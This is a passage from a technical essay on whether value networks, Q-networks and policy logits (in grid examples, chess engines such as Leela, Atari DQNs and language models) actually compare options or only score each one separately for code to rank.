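Suppose that on the open grid, with the goal two squares east, mud is added to the square north of the agent, so that stepping onto it carries an extra penalty of 2. The value of moving north drops from −4 to −6, but moving east is still worth −2, so V* is still −2. Now suppose a network has learned a rule of thumb that estimates value as the negative of the distance to the goal, minus half a point for each muddy square next to the agent. The rule could be useful on average, because nearby mud is often in the way. Here its output would fall from −2 to −2.5, which would show that the network was responding to mud in general and not to the value of the best move.

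The test suits only heads that are meant to estimate V*. For the agent that goes north half the time, the extra penalty of 2 lowers the correct V^π by 1, from −3 to −4, so a head that estimates V^π should drift. In general, if the policy and the values of the other actions stay the same, reducing an action's value lowers V^π by the size of the reduction times the probability of taking that action.

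This edit is harder to make in chess, because adding a pawn to spoil one move can easily change the value of another. Researchers would need a strong engine to confirm that the best line was still best, and engine scores can be misleading. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a position that the engine Stockfish scored as an advantage of about six pawns for Black, but in which a deeper search found a forced mate.

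The published tests most similar to this one avoid editing the board. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared a chess engine's evaluation before and after a move. In one check, the player had only one legal move, so playing it should not change the evaluation. In another, they played the move that the engine recommended. This discards all the other moves, but if the evaluation is V* and the recommended move is the best one, the evaluation should stay almost the same.

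When Leela searched 400 positions per evaluation, its value shifted by more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, after the recommended move in 2.6 per cent of positions. Without search, it shifted by that much in 32.9 per cent. V* doesn't change after the best move, so the raw network's frequent shifts could mean that its estimates are poor. But an accurate V^π would also shift, because playing the best move removes any chance of choosing a worse one, which should improve the expected result under an imperfect policy. The check can't distinguish between these explanations.

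Passing the second-best test would not reveal the mechanism either. The distance network passes it perfectly because it has no input for mud. A companion test moves the mud to the square east of the agent and gives it an extra penalty of 5. East is now worth −7, but the agent can walk around the mud in four steps, so V* falls only to −4. The distance network still outputs −2, so it fails this test.

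A network that passed both tests on many new layouts would be behaving as a maximum does. Its output would stay level when a move other than the best got worse, fall when the best move got worse, and stop falling at the value of the second-best move. That would be good evidence against crude rules of thumb. But any network that outputs V* exactly will pass all such tests, including one that counts ticks outward from the goal with suitable delays for mud. To tell such networks apart, researchers have to intervene on their internals. The four-score network has an internal score for north, which the distance network lacks. If researchers raised that score from −4 to −1, the output would rise to −1 although nothing on the grid had changed.

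## Choosing by feeding options to the network one at a time

A network that outputs a single number can still drive a strong player if ordinary program code runs it once for every option. At each turn, the program:

1. lists the legal actions;
2. works out the state that each action leads to;
3. runs the network on each of those states, in a separate forward pass;
4. takes the action with the best score.

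When actions also bring immediate rewards, the program adds them in, so its rule is

chosen action = argmax over a of [R(s,a) + γ × V(s′)]

where s′ is the state that follows from action a.

The distance network shows how little the weights need to compute, since it scores squares but not moves. On the open grid, with the goal two squares east of the agent, the program feeds the network the square to the east and gets −1, then the squares to the north, south and west and gets −3 for each. Adding the reward of −1 for the step gives −2 for east and −4 for the rest. These are the optimal action values, and argmax returns east. The program and the network together play perfectly on the open grid.

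The network scores each candidate move in a separate pass. The score for east is the same whether or not the program also scores north, and the order of the passes doesn't affect it. Programs often run the passes together in a batch to save time, but no information crosses from one item in the batch to another. The program compares the candidate moves only in the last step, using code that a programmer wrote rather than the network's learned weights. The network could still compare other things within a pass. For example, when it scores the chess position after a sacrifice, it might compare the opponent's possible replies. The loop doesn't require such a comparison and provides no evidence of one.

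In a variant of the loop, the network receives the current state and one action, and outputs Q(s,a). The program no longer has to work out the next state, because the network has to account for the action's effects. Unlike a DQN, which outputs all its action values in one pass, this network scores one action per pass, and the program still compares the scores.

### Three ways to pick a chess move

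In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of loop for chess, and a player that needs no loop, to test how much of a search engine's evaluations a network could learn. They took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to score every position, and every legal move in each position, as a percentage chance of winning. They treated the legal move with the highest score as the best.

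From these labels they trained three kinds of predictor, all with the same transformer design. The action-value predictor receives a board and one move and estimates Stockfish's score for that move. The program runs it on every legal move and chooses

argmax over legal a of Q(s,a)

The state-value predictor receives only a board and estimates the chance of winning for the player whose turn it is. After a move, that player is the opponent, so the program looks for the lowest score:

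argmin over legal a of V(s′)

The third predictor uses behavioural cloning, which means learning to copy another player's choices. It receives the current board and outputs a probability for each of the 1,968 moves that can occur in chess. The program runs it once and chooses

argmax over legal a of P(a given s)

The loop supplies the list of options as well as taking the maximum. When Ruoss and colleagues used the action-value predictor to score all 1,968 moves, the highest-scoring move was legal on only 0.5 per cent of ordinary test boards. Training had never adjusted the predictor's scores for illegal moves, so they were arbitrary. The behavioural-cloning network's top move was legal on 99.5 per cent of the same boards, so that network had itself learned to leave out illegal moves.

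The program can also change the choice of move after the network has finished, without altering the network's weights. The predictors receive no move history, so they can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The program therefore checks for this and sets the score of such a move to 50 per cent. Completely winning positions caused another problem. In one game, a player had a forced mate in three moves and another in five. Both fell in the highest score band, so the scores did not separate them, and the program chose the slower one. A player that keeps switching between winning plans can fail to finish the game, so Ruoss and colleagues made the program call Stockfish when the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent.

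The largest action-value player, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, although only 2299 against other programs. These are Elo ratings, the usual scale of chess strength, on which a player 100 points ahead should score about 64 per cent against the weaker one. To compare the three kinds of predictor, Ruoss and colleagues used small networks with 9 million parameters, trained on data from a million games:

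| Predictor | Input to one pass | Passes per move | Puzzles solved | Best move found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | Board and one move | One per legal move | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| State-value | Board after one move | One per legal move | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| Behavioural cloning | Current board | One | 65.7% | 56.7% |

A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds every move of the solution. The last column gives the share of ordinary test positions in which the player chose Stockfish's best move.

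Ruoss and colleagues warn that the action-value predictor, which looks clearly better, had far more training data. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games yielded 1.6 billion action values and only about 55 million state values. When they trained all three predictors on 40 million examples each, the lead disappeared. In a tournament between the three, the action-value player finished 252 points above the behavioural-cloning player and the state-value player finished 264 points above it. The 12-point gap between the action-value and state-value players is well within the margin of error. The action-value predictor was still better only at ranking the full list of moves.

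In this experiment, the state-value and action-value networks played equally well. Both scored one possibility per pass, and the same kind of code compared the scores. This was true even though an action value sounds closer to a comparison than a state value does, because it belongs to an option.

Ruoss and colleagues suspect that behavioural cloning did worse because its labels gave only the best move, not how good the other moves were. They expect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. The behavioural-cloning player also ran its network only once per turn, while the others ran theirs about 30 times, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of feeding in options one at a time.

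### What the loop adds to a value head

The same question arises for networks that have both a policy head and a value head. Ruoss and colleagues made players from Leela and AlphaZero that used only one head. The policy-only player ran the network once and took the most probable move. The value-only player ran it on the position after each legal move and took the move with the best value. Their tournament ratings, with puzzle scores in brackets, were:

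| Program | Policy head only | Value head only | Both heads, with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |

The value-only players lead their policy-only counterparts by 126 and 215 Elo points, so by the usual formula they should score roughly 67 and 78 per cent against them. One could conclude that the value head has learned more than the policy head about which move is best.

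The value head can't choose a move on its own. The loop gives it every legal move and the exact board that follows each one, so the network doesn't have to propose moves or predict their effects on the board. The loop also runs the network many more times than a policy-only player does. Leela's policy-only player took 4.3 milliseconds per position, while its value-only player took 116.8, about 27 times as long and roughly the same as Leela's tree search.

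The loop alone doesn't explain the gain either. If the value head gave every board the same score, the loop would choose moves arbitrarily. The playing strength depends on both good scores and a full enumeration of the moves. We can't tell from the ratings how much each contributes, because the tournament included no player that used as many passes on the policy head.

Other evidence suggests that the loop contributes substantially. In the Leela puzzles discussed earlier, the value head gave the player a much higher chance of winning after the winning move than before it. The weights were the same both times, but the position was much easier to judge once the move was on the board. The loop gives a value-only player this help for every legal move on every turn.

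### A loop with poor scores

The loop ensures that something compares the options, but the scores may still be a poor basis for choosing between them. In the robot study by Gao, Cao and colleagues, for example, the value head estimated the value of situations well but ranked actions poorly.

In their experiments, the robot's policy proposes a short sequence of movements, and the program makes six variants by shifting it in different directions. For each candidate, the model predicts the scene that would follow, and the value head scores that scene. The program can then carry out the candidate with the highest score. On one set of simulated tasks, choosing by the results of three trial runs of each candidate would have raised the success rate on a fresh run by 11 percentage points over the policy's own proposal. Choosing by the value head's scores lowered it by about 10 points, and choosing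 at random lowered it by about as much.

One version of the value head, taken partway through its extra training, ranked less poorly. Its ranking of slightly shifted movements had a correlation of 0.18 with their outcomes. For candidates that the policy had sampled, the correlation stayed within 0.05 of zero for all versions. This is weaker evidence against the value head because those candidates usually ended within a few millimetres of each other, so there was little difference to detect.

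Scoring options in separate passes also adds noise, because this model uses random numbers to predict a scene and normally draws different ones for each candidate. The noise was about ten times as large as the differences between candidates. When Gao, Cao and colleagues scored the same six candidates twice, the two rounds agreed on the best one only 15 to 27 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Using the same random numbers for every candidate made the ranking stable, but it was still uninformative.

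Training on alternatives helped. Gao, Cao and colleagues restarted the simulator from the same moment many times, tried different movements and recorded which succeeded. They used these records to train a simple model that ranks candidates from the network's internal activity, and a second model that predicts when the policy's own proposal will fail. The program considers alternatives only when the second model predicts a failure. This raised success from 76.9 to 81.6 per cent on familiar tasks and from 62.6 to 69.8 per cent on tasks that were absent from the selector's training. Picking a random alternative at the same moments made the robot perform worse, so the ranking model contributed to the improvement.

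The training data for this improved ranking model came from comparing alternatives, so its scores are better suited to choosing between them. But the model still gives each candidate its own score, and ordinary code outside the network picks the highest.

### When the policy and the successor values disagree

A loop over successor positions can also pick a different move from the one that the same network's policy head picks in one pass. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* documents this in Leela. The study uses the logit lens, which switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and passes the activity to the policy head to show what move it would choose if the network stopped there. The resulting players get stronger with depth, from a rating of about 350 with no layers to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

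The study uses the name forgotten puzzles for the ones discussed earlier, where the correct move leads in some middle layer but not in the final policy. One of them requires a rook sacrifice:

| Move | Policy after layer 10 | Policy after layer 13 | Final policy | Value head after the move: win | Value head after the move: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook sacrifice | 88.0% | 61.0% | 12.1% | 97.9% | 0.2% |
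| Rook check | 2.0% | 16.9% | 40.4% | 0.8% | 73.6% |
| Quiet rook move | 0.9% | 5.0% | 23.0% | 0.9% | 63.3% |

The policy-only player gives the check, which doesn't win. A value-only player built from the same weights would play the sacrifice, because no other legal move leads to a position with a winning chance above 1 per cent.

This puzzle is typical. In 97.0 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher winning chance to the position after the correct move than to the position after the policy's move.

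A middle layer could rank the right move first by luck. The study found that earlier layers favour aggressive moves, and 87.3 per cent of the solutions involve a sacrifice, so simply favouring attacking moves would sometimes give the right answer. To test this, the study repeated experiments that Jenner and colleagues had run on puzzles that Leela solves. Those experiments had identified the attention head described earlier. They had also shown that activity on the squares where later moves will land affects the choice of the first move, and that probes can predict the player's second move from activity on the first move's square.

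The same signs of look-ahead appeared in the forgotten puzzles. In puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after the second-last layer, cutting the single attention link from the later move's square to the first move's square stopped the correct move from ranking first 29.9 per cent of the time. Cutting all 4,095 other links in that attention head did so 9.8 per cent of the time. Since the information can also travel by other routes, 29.9 per cent is a lower bound. Look-ahead therefore contributes to many of these intermediate solutions, though the experiment doesn't show that it produces all of them.

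The researchers attribute the reversal to a learned preference for safe play. In 68.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the move that replaces the solution is a quiet one. When they adjusted the activity after layer 13 so that the network put less weight on guarding against the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the reversal. But on a broader set of puzzles, the adjusted network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved, so the adjustment probably makes it play less cautiously in general, rather than only restoring solutions it had already found.

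The training target doesn't explain the errors. Leela's policy head, like KataGo's, learns to imitate a tree search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move on average, so a policy head that matched its target would have chosen the right move. The search succeeds because it plays the move on the board and the value head then evaluates the resulting position correctly.

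The 97.0 per cent figure rules out a simple account in which the policy head always picks the move leading to the position that the value head would rate highest. But the researchers got the values of the successor positions by running the network on two further boards, separately from the pass in which the policy head chose its move. The two heads therefore don't contradict each other about the same input. On the original board, the value head usually misses the win as well.

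The figure also does not apply to ordinary positions. Every puzzle has one clearly winning move, and the study kept only puzzles in which the policy missed that move but, once it had been played, gave each later move of the solution a probability above 50 per cent. In these positions, the win is likely to be easy to recognise after the first move.

The disagreement also doesn't show whether the policy's own pass compares moves. The trained weights might compare them using other quantities, such as a mixture of expected gain and safety, and the sacrifice might score lower than another move in the last layer. Alternatively, the last layer might lower the scores of sacrifices without taking the other moves into account. In either case, the probability of the sacrifice would fall and the probabilities of other moves would rise, because the softmax makes them sum to one. We can't tell which of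 these happened from the value head's evaluations of the successor positions.

### Searchless chess since 2024

Later chess networks have moved away from evaluating moves one at a time. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) surveys searchless chess, meaning strong play with almost no search during the game. It describes the action-value player of Ruoss and colleagues as a depth-one move selector, because that player examines each legal move but looks no further ahead. Among its successors, DiffuSearch builds an implicit form of search into the way its network generates moves, and another system navigates a learned map of positions arranged by value. Chessformer, a newer Leela network that plays from one pass of its policy head, is the strongest of these successors in games against other programs, with a rating of about 2374.

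Miłosz and colleagues trained Chessformer further by letting it play against itself without search. For each move it played, the training code calculated

advantage = (1 − value after the move) − value before the move

Subtracting the opponent's expected score from 1 gives the player's own. A positive result makes the move more likely to be chosen again. The training code can thus use the value head's rating of a successor position to correct the policy head, one played move at a time, without scoring the alternatives. In five of the six recovered puzzles examined closely, the original value head already rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's chosen move. This is the same kind of mismatch between the heads as in the forgotten puzzles, and here it helped train the policy head.

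The improvement was small. After about 2,000 training steps, the best versions of the method solved nearly 95 per cent of a set of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9 per cent, and gained between 12 and 17 rating points, with a margin of error of about 8. Training mostly helped where the original policy had already come close to choosing the correct move. It fixed about 41 per cent of the wrong choices where the policy had given the correct move a probability above 30 per cent, and none where that probability was below 5 per cent. Training does not test where a move leads if the policy almost never plays it, whereas a loop over all legal moves would score that move like any other.

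Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8 per cent of the puzzles but lost about 258 rating points in full games. Puzzle results, including those from the forgotten puzzles, may therefore be a poor guide to how a network chooses moves in full games.

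## Why a row of Q-values or logits is not a learned comparison

A deep Q-network scores all the available actions in a single forward pass. The resulting row of numbers can be sorted from best to worst, so it looks much more like a comparison than a single state value or the score from a network that receives one action at a time as input. A policy head also outputs a row, with one logit per action.

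### How a deep Q-network produces and learns its scores

Mnih and colleagues published the best-known deep Q-network in 2015, for Atari games, and Wang and colleagues kept its lower layers when they built their dueling network. The input is a short stretch of video from the game. Three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the picture, feed two ordinary layers. The last layer has one output unit for each action in the game, and Atari games have between 3 and 18 actions. Each output unit computes

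Q(s,a) = w_a · h + b_a

Here h is the list of numbers from the layer below, and the weights w_a and the constant b_a are used only for action a. The program then applies argmax to the row.

On the open grid, a network with twelve hidden units can compute the optimal row of Q-values exactly. As before, dx is how far east the goal is, and dy is how far north it is.

| Action | Optimal action value | Value when dx = 2 and dy = 0 |
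|---|---|---|
| East | −1 − \|dx − 1\| − \|dy\| | −2 |
| North | −1 − \|dx\| − \|dy − 1\| | −4 |
| South | −1 − \|dx\| − \|dy + 1\| | −4 |
| West | −1 − \|dx + 1\| − \|dy\| | −4 |

The formulas contain six different absolute values, and each takes two ReLUs to compute. East and west share |dy|, and north and south share |dx|, but no formula contains another action's value. The resulting network is the four-score network from the discussion of state values, without its final maximum.

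Q-learning trains such a network by reducing the loss

loss = (target − Q(s,a))²

As before, the target is the reward plus the discounted highest action value that an older copy of the network gives for the next state. Suppose a half-trained network outputs −3 for east, −3.5 for north and −4 for the other two moves. If the agent steps east and the target is −2, the loss is 1, and training raises the output for east towards −2. The other three outputs don't appear in the loss. The loss would still be 1 if the output for north were −10 or +10, so it doesn't depend on whether the network orders the moves correctly at this step of training.

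Wang and colleagues say that an update in an ordinary Q-network changes the value of one action and leaves the rest untouched. This is exactly true of the output units' own weights, but the update also changes the trunk's weights. All the outputs depend on the trunk, so the other actions' scores can drift. How far they drift depends on which weights they share with the updated action, not on which action currently scores higher.

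Computing the target does involve a comparison, but the training code performs it. The code runs the older copy of the network on the next state and takes the maximum of its outputs. The network being trained receives only the resulting number. Designers can change this comparison without altering the network. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained theirs with double DQN, which addresses a known problem, that the maximum of noisy estimates tends to be too high. If three moves are all worth −4 but the network estimates them at −3.5, −4 and −4.5, the maximum is −3.5. Double DQN uses the current network to pick the action and the older copy to score it, so one overestimate is less likely to inflate the target.

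An accurate Q(s,a) has to reflect the best move available after a, but a network can output a value that equals a maximum without computing that maximum. The same is true of V*(s), where the maximum is over the moves available in s.

### The case against reading a comparison into the row

The argument about Q-values runs as follows:

1. The output format includes a number for every action, whatever the weights are. A network with random weights also outputs a full row.
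2. The network can compute each number separately, without using the others.
3. If the separate estimates are accurate enough, they will be in the right order.
4. Therefore a full and correctly ordered row does not show that the network compared the actions.

The third premise, stated precisely, is that argmax finds the best action whenever the error in each estimate is smaller than half the gap between the best action and the second-best. In the grid, the best move is worth 2 more than any other. If every error is less than 1, the estimate for east is above −3 and the others are below −3, so argmax returns east. Similarly, you can find the warmest of four rooms by reading a thermometer in each, although no thermometer responds to the temperature of another room.

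A researcher can check the second premise on the grid network by deleting an output unit. The network outputs −2 for east and −4 for north, south and west. Deleting the unit for north leaves the other outputs at −2, −4 and −4. Deleting the unit for east instead leaves the other three at −4, and the program's choice changes because it must now break a tie between three poor moves. If the scores had been suppressing one another, removing the highest should have raised the rest.

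This result holds for any standard DQN, however well it plays, because no unit in its last layer receives input from another unit in that layer. It rules out a comparison between the output units, but not one in the layers below them.

### Comparisons in the shared trunk

Those who think a row of Q-values or logits is a learned comparison can point to the trunk that all the outputs depend on. The trunk might score the moves and compare them before passing the results to the output units.

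This is possible, and a small example shows how it could work. Let a be a score for east and b a score for north, and suppose the trunk computes

total = a + b

east's lead = ReLU(a − b)

north's lead = ReLU(b − a)

The output units can then recover both scores:

Q(east) = ½ × (total + east's lead − north's lead)

Q(north) = ½ × (total − east's lead + north's lead)

With scores of −2 and −4, the total is −6 and the leads are 2 and 0, so the outputs are −2 and −4. This trunk relates the two moves, and the choice depends on the leads, since setting both to zero would make both outputs −3. Yet on every square, its outputs for these moves match those of the twelve-unit network, which never relates them. In both networks, deleting one output unit leaves the other unchanged. So we can't tell from the row of outputs or the deletion test which kind of trunk produced the row.

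A DQN's trunk is likely to do less comparing than a network that outputs only a move. The agent sometimes takes poor actions during training, and the loss then requires accurate values for them too. A trunk that kept only the best action's score would do badly on those steps. In the example above, the output units have to undo the comparison to recover the two scores, so the comparison doesn't help.

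Comparing later moves in the trunk might be more useful, because the value of a step east depends on the best step after it. Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility when they suggested that an expressive DQN could learn something like TreeQN's built-in search. Both considerations are about what training is likely to favour, so deciding whether a particular network compares moves in its trunk would require examining the trunk.

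### Small gaps between large values

Q-values in real networks seem to need more care than those in the grid. After training a double DQN on Seaquest, a submarine game, Wang and colleagues measured the average gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values in the states that the agent visited. It was about 0.04, roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of the average state value of about 15. If the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, errors of just over 0.02 in opposite directions could reverse their order. Separate estimates seem unlikely to be so precise, so one might conclude that the network must compare the leading actions with each other.

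The agent's ordering of actions was informative, since this kind of network scored about 16,453 points in Seaquest, compared with 68 for random play and about 42,055 for a human player. But a useful order requires only that the differences between outputs be accurate. If the true values are 15.04 and 15.00 and both estimates are 1 too low, the outputs are 14.04 and 14.00, and the right action still comes first. Such errors are likely because the outputs share a trunk. If the trunk underestimates how dangerous a situation is, all the action values will be too high.

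The formula for the output units also shows where the precision can come from. The difference between two outputs is

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = (w_a − w_b) · h + (b_a − b_b)

The network never has to compute this difference between the two outputs. The difference results from two sets of weights that training has adjusted over many updates, and only the program's argmax uses it. Training can therefore make the outputs precise in advance, just as a manufacturer can calibrate two thermometers to a hundredth of a degree without connecting them.

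Wang and colleagues warn that when the gaps between action values are as small as in Seaquest, a little noise in the updates can reorder the actions and make the agent's policy switch abruptly. This fits a network that estimates each action's value separately better than one that carefully weighs the actions against each other. However, they describe this only as a risk and did not measure how often it happened. The reported gap is also between the network's estimates, so it may differ from the gap in true value, and an average of 0.04 could include many states where the choice hardly matters and a few where it matters a great deal.

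### A comparison built into the network

Wang and colleagues designed the dueling network partly to cope with these small gaps. A fixed formula combines the output of its value stream, V, with the outputs of its advantage stream, A:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − mean of A(s,a′) over all actions a′

The formula needs the last term because V + A alone doesn't determine what each stream should output. Adding 100 to V and subtracting 100 from every advantage would give the same Q-values. Wang and colleagues also found that using V + A alone worked poorly in practice.

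In the grid, the advantage stream might output 1.5 for east and −0.5 for the other moves. Their mean is 0, so with V = −3.5 the Q-values are −2, −4, −4 and −4. Subtracting the mean advantage makes the Q-values average to V, so V has to be −3.5 here, whereas the optimal state value is −2 and the value under the half-east, half-north policy is −3. Now suppose there are walls on the three sides facing away from the goal, so that the correct Q-values are −2, −3, −3 and −3. The optimal state value is still −2, but the value stream's correct output rises to −2.75. Anyone who reads this stream as a measure of how good the situation is will see an improvement, although only the bad moves have changed.

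Wang and colleagues acknowledge that V and A lose their original meaning under this formula and are off by a constant, although the constant can differ from state to state. They also considered subtracting the highest advantage instead of the mean, which would make the value stream equal the highest Q-value, −2 in both grids. They preferred the mean because training was more stable. With the maximum, all the advantages have to adjust whenever the best action's advantage changes.

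Unlike the outputs of an ordinary Q-network, these outputs depend on one another. If a researcher removes north from the advantage stream, the mean of the remaining advantages rises from 0 to about 0.17, and the Q-value of each remaining move falls by that amount. As Wang and colleagues stress, the formula is also part of the network, and training passes corrections back through it.

The formula fails two of the conditions for a learned comparison. The designers chose it, so it would relate the advantages in the same way even if the weights were random. Its result also doesn't affect the choice, because it subtracts the same number from every action.

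The dueling design changes how the network learns. Suppose training could adjust the outputs of the two streams directly, and the target for east is higher than its current Q-value. An update that raised the Q-value for east by 0.7 would also raise each of the others by 0.3, because most of the correction goes into the shared value. Experience with one action therefore helps set the level for all of them. The dueling network beat an ordinary Q-network of similar size on 43 of 57 Atari games, and on 26 of the 30 games with 18 actions. In Seaquest it scored about 50,254, but that score is weak evidence that it orders close actions better, since a version with an improved way of choosing training examples scored only 932.

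### Why softmax probabilities always compete

The outputs of a policy head seem to compete, because raising one logit lowers the probability of every other action. If the logits in the grid are −2 for east and −4 for the rest, east has a probability of about 71 per cent. Raising the logit for north to −2 cuts this to 44 per cent, although the logit for east has not changed.

The softmax formula causes this. All the probabilities share a denominator, so a larger term for north lowers the probability of every other action. A small increase in the logit of action a lowers the probability of action b by about that increase times the product of their two probabilities. This rule doesn't involve the network's weights, so it holds equally for an untrained network. Raising north's logit doesn't change the ratios between the other actions' probabilities. East remains about 7.4 times as probable as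 south because their logits still differ by 2.

Deleting the output for north has a different effect in each of the three designs:

| Design | Before (east, north, south, west) | After deleting north (east, south, west) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-network | −2, −4, −4, −4 | −2, −4, −4 |
| Dueling network | −2, −4, −4, −4 | −2.17, −4.17, −4.17 |
| Softmax policy | 71.1%, 9.6%, 9.6%, 9.6% | 78.7%, 10.7%, 10.7% |

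The logits for the other three options would stay at −2, −4 and −4, but a researcher who looked only at the probabilities might report that north had been suppressing them. To find suppression that the network has learned, researchers have to measure values computed before the softmax.

The softmax also makes the actions compete during training, which Q-learning doesn't do. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate example responses. The correction to each logit is proportional to the difference between the model's probability for that option and the target probability. If the example goes east, training pushes up the logit for east in proportion to 0.289, which is 1 minus its current probability, and pushes down each of the others in proportion to 0.096. A policy head's logits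 therefore come to reflect how options rank against each other, even for options that never appear in the examples.

Each training update compares the logits, which is a reason to expect them to rank options well. But that comparison is part of the loss function, which the designers chose. After training, a logit can be a separate weighted sum of the trunk's activity, just like a Q-value.

### Where logits and Q-values coincide

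Several results in reinforcement learning go further and identify logits with Q-values. They start from a modified goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy always takes an action with the highest value. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, also called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent receives a bonus for acting unpredictably. For a single choice, it maximises

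sum over a of π(a) × Q(a) + τ × H(π)

where H(π) = −sum over a of π(a) × log π(a). H is the entropy, which is highest when all the actions are equally likely, and the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain. This requires the quantity Q(a) − τ × log π(a) to be the same for every action. Calling the shared quantity V and rearranging gives

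log π(a) = (Q(a) − V) ÷ τ

Since the probabilities must sum to one, V is also fixed:

V = τ × log of the sum over a of e^(Q(a) ÷ τ)

The best policy is a softmax of the Q-values divided by the temperature. If the payoff is −2 for east and −4 for each of the other three actions, and the temperature is 1, V is about −1.66. East then has a log probability of −0.34, or a probability of 71 per cent. V is higher than the best payoff because it includes the bonus for randomness. With a temperature of 0.1, the agent almost always goes east and V is almost exactly −2.

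Researchers call this V a soft state value, because it behaves like a blurred maximum. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reaches the same formulas from probability theory. In his version, each step has a probability of e^r of counting as optimal, Q is the log of the probability that the rest of the run is optimal after a given action, and V is the same before the action is known. Over several steps, when actions have predictable effects, the two are linked by

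Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

This is the soft Bellman equation, and a set of Q-values that satisfies it is a soft Q-function.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, used these formulas to connect Q-learning, which adjusts a predicted value towards a target, with policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which raise the probability of actions that turned out well. They rewrote each Q-value as the soft state value plus τ times the action's log probability relative to a fixed reference policy. When they substituted this into the squared error of Q-learning, the resulting update split into a policy-gradient term and a term that corrects the state value. They also built a Q-learning method whose learning closely matched that of A3C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

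If the same network can receive the same updates whether its outputs are called Q-values or logits, then we can't tell from the name how it computes them. This equivalence therefore counts against reading logits as evaluations of the options. Schulman and colleagues also remark that the Q-values learned in practice are very inaccurate, and that it is not well understood why Q-learning works as well as it does. Their partial explanation is that Q-learning is really a policy-gradient method. On that account, how the scores compare with each other after the network has produced them matters more than their accuracy as forecasts.

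### Language-model logits as Q-values

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, so each token in its vocabulary is an option. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Adding that token to the text gives the next state. The paper shows that direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, amounts to learning a soft Q-function. It also concludes that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

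Later papers phrase the claim more like a discovery about models. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, describe a powerful reward model as already latent in any language model trained to predict the next token. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that language models learn an implicit Q-function. *LC-ERD* (2026) aims to prove that the logits are mathematically equivalent to optimal Q-values, and adds that a model implicitly constructs a reward function during training.

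If language models really estimated the future reward from every possible token, their logits would be scores for tens of thousands of options on a common scale. That would satisfy one of the conditions for a learned comparison, though it would still leave the comparing to the softmax. But the proofs establish less than this. The clearest version is in Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), *Direct Value Optimization*, and it has three steps:

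1. Take the model's logits and define Q(s,a) to be the logit of token a after text s.
2. Define V(s) as the soft state value of those logits. The model's softmax is now identical to the formula for the optimal policy.
3. Define the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′). The soft Bellman equation now holds as well.

The derivation uses only the fact that the model ends in a softmax, and it defines the reward as whatever value makes the equation hold.

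The same steps work for a network that ignores its input. Suppose an agent on the grid makes exactly two moves, and its logits are always 2 for west and 0 for the other directions, wherever the goal is. The whole network is four constants. With a temperature of 1, the soft state value of these logits is log(e² + 3), or about 2.34, and V is 0 when the run is over. The third step gives these rewards:

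| Move | Reward for going west | Reward for any other direction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 − 2.34 = −0.34 | 0 − 2.34 = −2.34 |
| Second | 2 | 0 |

For an agent with these rewards and an entropy bonus, going west 71 per cent of the time is optimal, and the four constants are its optimal soft Q-values, so all the equations hold. Yet the network evaluates nothing, and it goes west just as often when the goal is in the east as when it is in the west. A lookup table or a network with random weights would also satisfy the equations if it ended in a softmax. Since networks satisfy them whether or not they compare options, satisfying them is no evidence either way.

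Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved, and that the logits have a free parameter. In the example, adding 10 to all the logits for the second move would raise every reward for that move by 10 and lower every reward for the first move by 10, but it would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. The agent's choices therefore don't determine which numbers are its Q-values.

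The implied reward turns out to be something quite familiar. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) adds it up over a whole response, and the soft state values cancel except for the one at the start:

total implied reward = log probability of the response + V(s₀)

where s₀ is the prompt. Two moves west have an implied reward of −0.34 + 2 = 1.66. Their log probability is −0.68, and adding the starting value of 2.34 also gives 1.66. Among responses to the same prompt, then, the one with the highest implied reward is simply the most probable one. The paper uses this cancellation to prove that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse Q-learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. The proof is sound, but it redescribes the training objective and leaves open what the trained layers do.

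### Whether the equations imply planning

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives a more careful argument for taking the connection seriously. It compares models that choose one token at a time with models that give a single score to each complete response. It proves that every model of one kind corresponds to exactly one of the other, if there is no limit on what functions the models can represent. It suggests that this helps explain how language models can plan ahead even though they only predict the next token.

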